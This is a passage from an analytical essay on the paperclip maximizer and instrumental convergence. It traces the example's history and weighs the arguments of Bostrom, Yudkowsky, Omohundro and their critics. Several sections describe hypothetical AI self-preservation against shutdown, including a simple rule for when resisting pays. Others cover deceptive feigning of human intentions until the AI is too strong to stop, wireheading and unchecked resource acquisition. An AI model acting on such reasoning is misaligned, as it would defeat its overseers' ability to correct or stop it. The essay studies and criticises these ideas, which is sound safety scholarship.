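It still seems more likely that Bostrom or Yudkowsky got the paperclip example from the other, or that both got it from someone else, than that they chose it independently within a few months. Bostrom was reading Yudkowsky's work closely enough to cite it, and both had written to the same list. Bostrom also reportedly appeared as a guest in SL4's chat room that September. The date of the email makes Yudkowsky the better guess for who used the example first, but an earlier dated draft from Bostrom's files could reverse that.

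Reference works have credited the paperclip maximizer in different ways. The old LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* included the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)", and an archived 2022 copy of Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* also names only Bostrom. Editors of the Alignment Forum's entry later changed its attribution to "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)", and then to a first mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. They cited no record of these conversations. They also renamed the example after "squiggles", the molecular shapes that Yudkowsky remembered. Yet LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* still quotes Bostrom's line about turning the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The earliest known mention is Yudkowsky's, but the story people retell comes largely from Bostrom's paper.

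### From mailing lists to a computer game

For about ten years the example circulated mostly among people who already followed debates about AI. By 2011 a LessWrong user had reported that the novelist who wrote *Robopocalypse*, about a robot uprising, had cited "Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario". In 2012 it came up on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, in a discussion of whether to call such a machine a "psychopath". The objection was that a psychopath departs from human norms, which had never applied to the paperclip maximizer.

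Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the paperclip maximizer to a much larger audience in 2014. An AI that manages production in a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into them. In the 2003 paper, the AI built factories after something had gone wrong with its goals, rather than starting out as the manager of one. The 2014 version is easier to picture, but it makes the story sound as if it were about a foolish order.

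Newspapers and magazines soon picked up the paperclip maximizer. In August 2014, LessWrong users shared a *Guardian* article that mentioned it, and in June 2016 they shared one from *The Economist*. In October 2017, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game. The player acts as an AI that starts by making paperclips one click at a time and ends by using up all the matter in the universe. By 2019, *The New Yorker* was writing about the game's philosophical depths.

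The example was also used to explain instrumental convergence. In 2016, Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which parts of the case for AI risk he denied, and instrumental convergence was second on the list. Yudkowsky explained it, as quoted in Caplan (2016), by saying that a paperclip maximizer doesn't hate you, but you're made of atoms that it can use to make paperclips. Bostrom had given Billy Brown much the same answer in 1999, but didn't use paperclips as the example.

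Yudkowsky liked the game but complained to Harris that the story had become "a little bit distorted in being whispered on". He said the people who build the first general AI will work in research laboratories and won't be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. People still tell the factory version. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun introduces the maximizer to his blog readers as a thought experiment about "poorly specified artificial intelligence", in which somebody gives a capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as it can.

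## What the paperclip example argues and where it is disputed

The story of the paperclip maximizer contains an argument with five premises:

1. The AI's final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, so no number is ever enough.
2. It places no value on anything else.
3. It is far more capable than people are.
4. Matter and energy are useful for making paperclips.
5. People use matter and energy that the AI could use instead, and they could interfere with its plans.

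Every extra tonne of metal means more paperclips, so the AI always gains by taking more. Because it values only paperclips, the loss of a forest or a city doesn't count against the gain. People occupy land, burn fuel and might switch the AI off, so it can expect to make more paperclips without them, and it is capable enough to get rid of them. If all five premises hold, the AI will probably destroy humanity, even if it doesn't hate anyone.

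The AI would gain far more from farmland, power stations and the ore beneath cities, and from making sure that nobody could stop it, than from the atoms in people's bodies, which Yudkowsky remarked it could use. An adult's body contains only about four grams of iron, enough for a handful of paperclips.

The argument supports claim (c), that the result will be disastrous, but only for an AI with this goal. Bostrom means it to apply more widely. It "doesn't have to be paper clips", he explained in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014). Matter and energy would help with a great many goals, but an AI with a different goal might eventually have enough of them, or might also care about people. Anyone extending the argument therefore has to defend the first two premises again.

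### Removing the premises one at a time

An AI with the same goal but roughly human intelligence would be more like an eccentric collector. An older version of the Alignment Forum's entry suggests that it might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start manufacturing them. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Chen (2014) describes such an AI realizing that it could get more paperclips if it were smarter, and improving itself until it can turn the Earth into a factory. But self-improvement isn't essential. LessWrong's entry describes a society so automated that a fairly modest AI could take it over with one narrow trick. The outcome depends on whether the AI is more powerful than the people who would oppose it, and therefore on their defences as well as its intelligence.

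An equally powerful AI that also valued people a little might still not spare them. The Earth has a mass of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ grams, so an AI that could use all of it could make about that many one-gram paperclips, or about $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ for each of eight billion people. If people needed the whole Earth to survive, the AI would spare them only if it valued each person more than that many paperclips. Yet an AI that took apart the planets but not the Sun would lose only about 0.2% of its material by sparing the Earth. Whether "a little concern" would protect people therefore depends on whether it is small compared with the value of one paperclip or with the value of the whole project.

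Matter helps to make paperclips, but it doesn't help with every goal. An AI that wanted there to have been more paperclips in 1950 would have no use for the Earth's resources, because it couldn't change the past.

If people could not interfere with the AI, it would have one less reason to harm them, but it would still seek the resources they use. A commenter on Caplan's blog doubted that this would lead it to harm them, arguing that killing people is an inefficient way to get resources and that an indifferent AI might just as well ignore them and move into space. That could be true of an AI that needed a limited supply, but a maximizer would use both the asteroids and the Earth, and it would start on the Earth.

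### A hundred paperclips

The obvious way to remove the first premise is to ask for a fixed number of paperclips. If the AI's goal is to have only 100, one box from a stationery shop would be enough.

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this might not stop it. Like the Riemann machine with its proof, the AI can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. If one count leaves even a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, the AI does better to recount, and it can also make spares. In a commentary on the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher reports that Bostrom then imagines the AI building a huge computer to help it consider obscure ways it might have failed.

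If the paperclips must keep existing, the AI also has a reason to protect them from rust, theft and people trying to reclaim the metal. Bostrom makes a similar point about an AI whose goal concerns only one small region of space. It might still use resources from everywhere else to fortify that region.

But protecting the paperclips also gives the AI a reason for restraint. Suppose seizing the world's computers for a recount carries a 1% chance that people will fight back and destroy the clips. Taking that risk to rule out a one-in-a-million chance of a miscount would make no sense. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might still take the same gamble, because it could gain a planet's worth of them. So a bounded goal makes an AI much less dangerous, unless the AI is almost certain to win.

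If an AI's goal is to have *made* 100 paperclips, nothing people do after it has made them can undo that, but the AI still has a reason to check that it did. The post *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals* uses this point to correct Gallow's example of an AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. The AI would deliver the milk first, but it might then turn the Earth into computers to confirm that it had. The post recommends including a deadline in the goal, because an AI that wants to deliver the milk within ten minutes has nothing to gain after that time. It argues that a repeated goal, such as making exactly 10 million paperclips every year, would also be fairly safe, because a war with humanity could ruin the next year's production.

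Another proposal is to let the AI stop once it is, say, 95% sure of success. Bostrom replies that the AI might not choose a method people would find natural. Taking over the world could also make it at least 95% sure, and since any plan above the threshold would satisfy its goal, the goal gives it no reason to prefer a modest one. Bostrom allows for exceptions, including a goal that penalizes plans with very wide effects on the world.

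A participant in *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 online discussion of the chapter, proposed a goal of that kind in plain English: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The participant asked why an AI that couldn't understand "without killing people" would be able to understand "make ten paperclips". But an AI can understand a sentence without having it as a goal, so its builders would still need a way to give it that goal.

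### A goal stated wrongly and a goal nobody chose

The argument works the same way however the AI acquired the goal of making paperclips. On Bostrom's account, its designers stated the goal wrongly, and the AI pursues it as stated. He gives the example of an AI told to make people smile. Telling jokes is slow, so it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Each time, the AI follows the instruction as worded, and its makers have to reword it.

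Yudkowsky says he had a different failure in mind, in which the makers try to give the AI one goal but training leaves it with another that they didn't intend. Suppose it ends up valuing objects with a certain curved shape. It can make more of them if each is as small as possible, so it fills space with molecular squiggles that wouldn't work as paperclips. Better wording wouldn't have prevented this, because the makers never specified the goal the AI learned.

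The editors who renamed the example the "squiggle maximizer" followed Yudkowsky's reading. According to the Alignment Forum's record of changes, they first wrote that "the originally intended lesson" was a failure of inner alignment, in which a system learns an unintended goal. A later edit attributed this claim to Yudkowsky, as something he "has since stated".

The more cautious wording is right. The new name arguably rewrites history, since neither known version from 2003 describes such a failure, and researchers only began to speak of "inner alignment" in 2019. Two months after the paperclip email, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that "the scary part" was someone getting the definitions wrong. That sounds more like a misspecified goal. But by 2006 he was certainly arguing about unintended learned goals,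 using smiling faces as his example.

### Training an AI on smiles

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001 that an AI's basic reward should be human happiness, which it would recognize from people's faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of failure in a draft chapter, warning that an AI trained this way might end up making tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

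In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario inconsistent because the AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to rule the world, yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky answered that it could distinguish them easily but might still put them in the same category. He compared it to a neural network in a possibly apocryphal story about the US Army. The network was supposed to learn to spot camouflaged tanks but learned to spot cloudy days, because the weather happened to differ between the photographs with tanks and those without. A much larger network trained on the same photographs could have made the same mistake, since both rules fitted the photographs.

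He also gave an example with 15 training items. Three are human smiles, which the trainers mark as good, and the other twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, which they mark as bad. The AI later becomes superintelligent and encounters new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. "Human smiles are good" and "smile shapes are good" both fit all the training items, but they give different answers for the smiley faces. The AI can't work out which rule its trainers meant by using more computing power, because the examples don't contain that information.

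Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as human, so an AI rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn to exclude smiley faces. He no longer wanted to fix the AI's idea of happiness in advance, and proposed that it keep learning from people's agreement or disagreement. Yudkowsky thought this had the same problem, because an AI that learned to value agreement might manufacture tiny molecular speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

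Yudkowsky is right that greater intelligence wouldn't by itself lead an AI to the intended rule. But Hibbard was also proposing more teaching, and a few smiley faces labelled as bad would rule out "smile shapes are good". Other wrong rules would still fit the examples, and an AI that had already learned one might resist further correction to protect its goal. Hibbard thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve.

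### Whether a superintelligence would know better

The psychologist Steven Pinker later made an objection much like Hibbard's to a wider audience. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he calls the paperclip and smiley-face scenarios "self-refuting". He says they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people mean. Pinker argues that interpreting people's intentions and balancing conflicting goals are part of intelligence. He says a robot told to "grab the waiter" would lift the man over its head only in a television comedy. He has since called a system that pursued only paperclips "artificially stupid", according to ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*.

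Bostrom had already answered this in 2014, in a passage that the IEET commentary quotes. He wrote that the AI may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what they meant. It might study their intentions only to pretend to share them until it was too strong to stop.

Pinker's own article supports Bostrom here. He criticizes people who assume that a very intelligent machine would want to conquer the world, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". By the same reasoning, knowing what people want is not the same as wanting it. An AI with a single final goal also has no conflicting final goals to balance. Even if Pinker calls such an AI stupid, it could still plan well enough to be dangerous.

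His objection is more convincing as advice to builders, who could use an AI's grasp of human intentions by training it to do what people mean. This is close to Hibbard's plan. It would be a safeguard if the training worked, but Yudkowsky's example of the molecular speakers illustrates how it might not.

Pinker also disputes the premise that the AI would be powerful enough. His later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* argues that without people's cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", since it couldn't build its own processors or robots. This is a good reason to doubt a takeover within days. But the need for cooperation gives less protection against an AI that people find useful, because they would cooperate willingly.

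### Whether anyone would build one

Bryan Caplan accepts much more of the argument than Pinker does. In his 2016 answer to Yudkowsky's challenge, Caplan agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice" and replied "Agree" to the statement of instrumental convergence. But he rejected the claim that an AI might very rapidly become far more capable than people. He said he would be grateful if self-driving cars arrived before his younger son was old enough to drive in ten years' time. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities within those ten years, although that is only weak evidence about how fast a superintelligence might develop.

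Caplan also rejected the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. He pointed out that humans aren't automatically nice either. The argument requires AIs to have a substantial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice, and he found this plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose. That worried him no more than un-nice governments already did. A greater role for AIs even made him slightly less worried, because human error and passion have played a large part in nuclear politics.

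Yudkowsky asked which of three things Caplan believed: that a paperclip maximizer smarter than people wouldn't be dangerous, that it would never get much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one by accident. To show how seriously he took rapid progress, he added that he would be "pretty shocked" if life as we know it still continued two years after an AI could pass for human in an unrestricted one-hour conversation testing every ability.

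Another reader thought Caplan had conceded too much, and suggested that if instrumental convergence is true, dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident, without a malevolent government. That doesn't follow, because instrumental convergence concerns what an AI would do if its goal left people out, and Caplan can accept it while thinking that AIs will rarely have such goals. Another comment gives a better reason to expect accidents, which is that every large computer program ever written has had bugs, and programmers recover from the worst by restarting the machine and restoring a backup, which they couldn't do for the world.

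### Corporations as paperclip maximizers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that something like the paperclip maximizer already exists. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Elon Musk's version of the example, in which an AI has the harmless-sounding task of picking strawberries. Chiang says we already have machines that lack remorse and insight, and "we just call them corporations" (quoted in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*). He thinks billionaires imagine that an AI would stop at nothing because that is how they run their own companies. In his view, they find it easier to picture the end of the world than the end of capitalism, so they imagine unchecked capitalism, in the form of an AI, ending the world.

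Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, accepts the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI but denies that it makes the AI imaginary. Stars already work in a similar way to a fusion power plant, he argues, and that doesn't make the power plant impossible. He writes that everyone at Facebook knows people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence could likewise understand human values without caring about them. Alexander adds that the fear of superintelligent AI didn't begin in Silicon Valley, and that technology billionaires took it up only later.

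Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about the dangers of capitalism and using AI to illustrate them. Read that way, Chiang's essay offers some support for claim (b), that capable agents will pursue widely useful means. Companies that sell strawberries, software and paperclips all seek money and often political influence. But unlike the AI in the thought experiment, they need staff, customers and courts, and a paperclip company stops expanding when it can't sell more paperclips.

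The two dangers could also combine. In 2003, Hibbard warned Yudkowsky that corporations would build the most powerful AIs and give them profit as a goal. Yudkowsky agreed that anyone trying this was a threat, but his reason was that they wouldn't understand AI well enough to avoid destroying the world.

### Systems trained on human text

Present AI systems don't fit the first two premises well. Developers train a language model to predict text that people wrote and then adjust it with feedback on its answers, rather than specifying a quantity for it to maximize. Training uses numerical scores, but maximizing those scores needn't become the system's goal. Evolution similarly favoured people who left many descendants, yet most people don't want as many as possible. A model trained on human writing might also acquire ordinary human concerns, including some regard for people, and these would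 compete with any single goal.

Another participant in *Superintelligence 12* had urged everyone to "drop the paperclip maximizers already" for a related reason. The economist Herbert Simon had observed that people usually settle for options that are good enough, and this participant thought a sensibly designed mind would do the same because combining all its aims into one number would take too much work. Someone replied that human minds are messy because evolution made them, whereas a person writing a mind from scratch could give it one utility function. That reply is less convincing now that developers train their most capable systems instead of writing them.

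Yudkowsky's argument no longer depends on an AI having a single simple goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (quoted in *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*), he and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence's preferences will be "complicated, practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours, however people train it. An AI with a thousand goals could be as dangerous as a paperclip maximizer if some of them were insatiable and none gave enough weight to people.

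The post replies that complicated preferences might restrain one another. People don't spend their lives checking that they have achieved one goal, because they have others to pursue, and some human goals, such as preserving biodiversity, conflict with using up the planet. The post admits that nobody can count on this. An AI whose only three goals were to own an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex might still turn the Earth into computers to make sure that none of the three items was fake.

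The objection succeeds against the paperclip maximizer as a description of current language models. It may also answer Yudkowsky and Soares, depending on which concerns training instils and how firmly. Their near-certainty goes well beyond what the smiling-faces example supports. Very many rules fit 15 training items, but far fewer, though still more than one, fit the trillions of words used to train a modern language model.

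## Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's list of shared goals

The Riemann machine and the paperclip maximizer each show how one harmless-sounding goal could end badly. Steve Omohundro set out to show that almost any goal could, and he chose chess as his example because nobody is afraid of it. "Surely no harm could come from building a chess-playing robot, could it?" Omohundro (2008) asks at the start of *The Basic AI Drives*. He answers that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and collect resources with no regard for other people's safety, even though nobody had told it to do these things.

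That March, Omohundro summarized the argument in Memphis at the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). An earlier speaker on the ethics of military robots had suggested that some listeners might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines weren't safe either. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he compares his robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

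Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". In the paper's abstract, he says they will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" and "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A well-behaved robot therefore counts against his claim only if nobody designed it to behave well.

### From playing chess to taking resources

By an intelligent system, Omohundro means an agent with any goal at all, whether it runs on neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

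Omohundro's argument begins with self-improvement. A change to the robot's software affects every game it plays afterwards. Suppose the robot wins half its games, and could skip 100 games to rewrite its program and win 55% from then on. It would lose 50 wins during the rewrite and then win 5 more games in every 100, so it would break even after 1,000 games. The rewrite is worthwhile if the robot has a million games ahead of it, but not if it has only ten. The argument therefore depends on the robot having a long future, which Omohundro takes for granted.

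Omohundro thinks trying to forbid self-improvement is hopeless. If programmers block access to the robot's code, the barrier becomes a problem for it to solve. If they give it a revulsion against editing its code, it might build a second machine to do the forbidden computing, or add a new layer of software and edit that instead. This is a good argument against banning particular methods. A robot that disliked becoming more capable by any means wouldn't look for a workaround, though its builders would have to define "more capable" well enough to leave no loopholes.

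A robot that edits itself could also damage its own goal by mistake, so it has a reason to study itself first. It also has a reason to state its goal clearly, because later versions will edit themselves too. If it values both chess and checkers, it needs a way to weigh one against the other. Omohundro expects it to end up with an explicit utility function and to choose consistently by it, since inconsistent choices waste resources. This prediction is the most disputed step in his argument.

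The next drive is to protect the utility function. Suppose the robot plays 1,000 games of chess a day, and someone wants to change it so that it values checkers equally and plays 500 games of each. The changed robot would score just as high by its new utility function. But the robot judges the change by its present utility function, which counts only chess, so the change would halve its score. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later restatement on Omohundro's website, also describes a chess robot that resists learning to value checkers.

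The robot must also avoid corrupting its own measure of success. It probably has a counter that records its wins. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing chess and raise the number directly. Researchers call this "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button all day and ignored food. Omohundro's remedy is to define the goal as winning games rather than raising the counter. That is sound advice, but builders still have to rely on some measurement to tell the robot when it has won.

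Self-protection needs the least argument. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces it to the observation that a robot can't play good chess while it is off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this and explain it to friends, while people at his lectures stood up and shouted at him. If the robot expects to play $N$ more games, resisting costs it the equivalent of $k$ games, and resistance works with probability $r$, it should resist when

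$$rN > k.$$

If resisting shutdown means giving up ten games and success would let the robot play 10,000 more, even a 0.2% chance of success makes resistance worthwhile. A robot facing permanent shutdown has very little to lose by resisting, because if it fails, it is shut down just as it would have been had it obeyed. If it expects people to repair it and switch it on again tomorrow, it has a reason to accept shutdown, because the repair would help it play better chess. Stuart Russell proposes changing another part of the calculation by making the machine unsure of its goal.

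A chess robot can protect itself by making copies of itself. If each of three copies has an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. Copies help if the robot's goal is as much good chess as possible, whichever machine plays it, but copying would only create rivals for a robot whose goal is to be world champion itself.

Finally, Omohundro argues that the robot will want space, time, matter and usable energy, because having more of them helps with almost every goal. He adds that the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The second point doesn't follow from the first, since the lack of concern has to come from the goal itself. Even an uncaring robot might rent computers with its prize money if it was too likely to be caught stealing them. The drive to acquire resources therefore supports claim (a) well, that some means are useful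 for a wide range of final goals. Claim (b), that capable agents will pursue those means, depends on what the agents would have to risk or give up. Claim (c), that the result will be disastrous, also requires a robot that is both indifferent to people and strong enough to defy them.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejects the whole argument. It points out that a chess program searches chess positions and that its goal has no meaning outside them. More computing power would let the program search further, but would never lead it to consider the plug on the wall. This is right about ordinary chess programs, which have long played better than any human without resisting shutdown. But Omohundro is describing a machine that chooses among actions in the world and can predict their effects. His argument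 therefore concerns the programs with a wider search space, which the post goes on to consider.

### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom took up the idea in 2012, calling Omohundro's papers "pioneering", and named it instrumental convergence. His thesis is that several instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Just before this, he makes the stronger claim that some goals are useful for almost any final goal and that almost any intelligent agent will probably pursue them. The exceptions he then lists fit the weaker wording better. In chapter 7 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he kept the thesis but changed "many intelligent agents" to "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents".

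Bostrom offers the thesis as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers are competent, people can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Without knowing either, people can still ask what would be useful to almost any agent. He expects this last method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. But it predicts only that an agent will pursue things like more resources, not how it will get them.

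He lists five goals. The table sets them beside Omohundro's drives, with the main exceptions that Bostrom allows.

| Omohundro's drives | Bostrom's instrumental goals | Bostrom's exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Self-preservation | Goals that don't extend into the future; agents whose copies can carry on |
| Protecting the utility function and the measurement of utility | Goal-content integrity | Winning others' trust; others' preferences about the agent's goals; final goals about one's own goals; storage costs |
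| Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement | Useless knowledge; high costs; access to expert advice; final goals that involve ignorance |
| Using resources efficiently | Technological perfection | High costs; no use for the technology; final goals or commitments that rule it out; dangers to the agent's own stability |
| Acquiring resources | Resource acquisition | Lack of cheap technology; rivals who already hold the resources |
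| Clarifying goals and choosing consistently | No separate entry | |

Bostrom's list is similar to Omohundro's, but he considers keeping one's goals more fundamental than survival, at least for software. A program that can copy itself or move to another computer doesn't need to preserve any one machine, as long as something with the same goal keeps running. He imagines populations of programs that swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to count goals than individuals.

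Part of the case for cognitive enhancement is the value of information. Decision theorists define this as the expected utility of choosing with the information minus that of choosing without it. In the umbrella example, with a 40% chance of dry weather, the best choice was to take the umbrella, which gave a utility of 5. With a perfect forecast, the walker could leave it at home on dry days and take it on wet ones, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The forecast is therefore worth 2. It would be worth nothing if the walker were going to take the umbrella whatever the forecast.

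This explains why an agent needn't want to know everything. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there for life and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs. At the other extreme, Bostrom expects an AI to value greater intelligence very highly if it has nearly limitless goals and could become the first superintelligence and shape the whole future.

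He defends the Luddites' resistance to new technology. Mechanical looms made weaving more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them rightly expected to lose their trade. Whether a technology is better depends on whose goals it is judged by. Even a world government with no outside rivals might avoid inventions that would help rebels.

Bostrom's most dramatic claims are about resource acquisition. He argues that an AI with mature technology would have uses for the resources of far more than one planet, whereas a person might stop acquiring them once comfortable. The AI could build one self-copying probe, whose copies could spread across much of the observable universe. Since acquiring these later resources would take almost no extra effort, even a slight use for them would justify the expansion.

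Bostrom considers whether an AI that cared much less about the distant future would eventually stop launching probes, and concludes that it wouldn't. Suppose the AI values anything a century away at one millionth of its present value. If it plans to launch a probe in a century, using resources worth 1 for an almost immediate return of 5, the plan still has positive value today because the discount shrinks both amounts equally. But if the return arrives a century after the launch, it is worth only five millionths at launch, less than the resources used, so the AI wouldn't launch the probe. Bostrom's argument therefore works for patient agents or quick returns, and the distances between stars make quick returns unlikely.

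Bostrom's five goals support claim (a) well, and his exceptions cover many of the cases where claim (b) fails. J. Dmitri Gallow later tested the list on agents with randomly chosen desires, and other researchers have proved mathematical versions of the thesis for simplified decision problems. Bostrom's argument for claim (c) depends on an AI having both great power and a goal that leaves people out. An AI that only wanted more digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits. Once it expected to calculate more by destroying people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

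### Goal-content integrity and Gandhi's pill

Bostrom had already argued in 2003 that an AI would keep its goal, much as a true friend wants to go on caring about you. He recommended giving a superintelligence a single, explicit top goal partly so that this reasoning would apply to it. This is risky because the design would also make a bad goal permanent.

Yudkowsky's example is Mahatma Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. *Preference stability*, an article on LessWrong, explains that Gandhi will refuse if he knows what the pill does, because he expects that he would then commit murders, which he objects to now. Yudkowsky has also used the argument to reassure people who think an AI that can rewrite its own code is bound to discard any good values its makers give it, since being able to change its values doesn't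 give it a reason to do so.

The argument works only if Gandhi judges the future by the values he has now. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ his present values and $V_t$ the values he will have at that time. He could try to maximize either of two totals:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

If Gandhi uses his present values to judge a pill that would make him enjoy killing, he counts the murders against it and refuses. If he counts only how satisfied he will be after taking it, the pill looks better, because a Gandhi who enjoyed killing might be very satisfied. By that measure, a pill that made him content with whatever happened would be better still. An AI built to maximize its own future satisfaction would likewise want to give itself the easiest possible goal. Goal-content integrity therefore holds for agents that judge the world by their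 present standards, which is how both Omohundro and Bostrom describe them.

Even Gandhi might take a pill that would make him willing to kill if he had a strong enough reason. A LessWrong user asked what he should do if only he could kill a researcher who was about to complete a disastrous AI. If his final goal is to minimize murders by anyone, he should take the pill when he expects it to prevent more deaths than it causes, but if his goal is never to kill anyone himself, he should still refuse. Omohundro's website gives a commercial example, in which an AI that is very short of money accepts payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. This could make sense if the AI would otherwise run out of money and shut down.

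An agent may also change its goals to win trust. Suppose the owners of a paperclip maximizer will switch it off unless it can prove that it cares about them. A promise wouldn't be enough, since the maximizer would break it as soon as doing so meant more paperclips. If the owners can inspect its goals, it might do better to acquire some real concern for them. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another case, in which an agent makes itself value revenge to deter others from harming it. Omohundro thought such exceptions odd, but they could matter a good deal if people become able to read an AI's goals reliably.

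The comparison with people is awkward because people often let their values change. Bostrom gives the example of someone who may not much like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already value becoming a parent or someone who cares about a child. In other cases, people may not know exactly what their values are, or may want to make them more consistent.

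These explanations are plausible, but anyone can protect the thesis from every counterexample by assuming a hidden goal that the change serves. Bostrom's 2003 caveat that humans may have no top goal seems a better explanation. If so, the human case matters for AI too, because an AI with equally messy motives might also let its goals drift. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, gives messy human motivation as one of four objections to the theory.

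An agent may also try to keep its goals and fail. *Preference stability* notes that a less advanced AI might not understand which changes to itself would preserve its goals. An AI might also find that its goal no longer referred to anything after its understanding of the world changed. For example, a machine built to protect people's souls would have to decide what to do if it concluded that souls don't exist.

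### Whether a capable agent must maximize utility

Omohundro's case for consistent choices starts with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She pays $20 to go from Chicago to New York, $20 to go on to Memphis, and $20 to return to Chicago. Each trip takes her somewhere she prefers, but she ends up back where she began with $60 less. Anyone selling tickets could keep her travelling until she ran out of money.

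Omohundro argues that competition gradually removes such preferences, both in markets and in evolution, but only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A self-improving AI could look for every possible weakness in advance and remove those that took little effort to fix. Omohundro appeals to a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann's work in the 1940s. As Omohundro summarizes it, any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility can be exploited.

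The traveller's case shows only that circular preferences are a problem, while the theorem also assumes, among other things, that the agent can compare every pair of options. A weakness also doesn't matter if nobody exploits it. Bostrom makes this point about inconsistent *beliefs*, which a clever bookmaker can exploit by offering a set of bets that is certain to lose the agent money. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of correcting them.

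Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in 2018. Even if an agent maximizes expected utility, this alone tells us almost nothing about how it will behave. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at every moment, and 0 to all the others. Nobody can exploit this robot, but it never looks for resources or guards its off switch. One can invent a utility function like this for any behaviour, including the traveller's, which is consistent if she values the journey itself.

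In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged the assumption that an agent must be able to compare all its options. A woman might have no preference between a career as a violinist and one as a cook, even if either job paid an extra £10 a year. If she were exactly indifferent, the extra money would decide it. She seems open to exploitation, because she might swap the violinist's job with the extra £10 for the cook's job, and then swap that for the violinist's job without the £10. Thornley answers that she can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She then refuses the second swap and loses nothing, although no utility function describes her preferences.

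One reply is that she could still do better by filling the gap in her preferences. Suppose a coin toss decides which career she starts in. On heads she will be a violinist with an offer to become a cook for £10 more, and on tails she will be a cook with an offer to become a violinist for £10 more. If she plans to turn down whichever offer she gets, she has an even chance of each career. If she plans to accept it, she has the same chances and ends up £10 better off. An agent that plans ahead therefore has some reason to act as if it could compare the two careers. But this is a reason to plan for the offers it expects, not to form a preference between every pair of things in the world.

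Shah's objection needs a different reply. People build and train AI systems to get results, not to twitch, so they will tend to select systems that act as if they cared about results. Shah accepts that people may have such reasons to build goal-directed AI, but argues that they don't follow from the theorem. That seems right, so the evidence for Omohundro's drives has to come from the systems people actually make.

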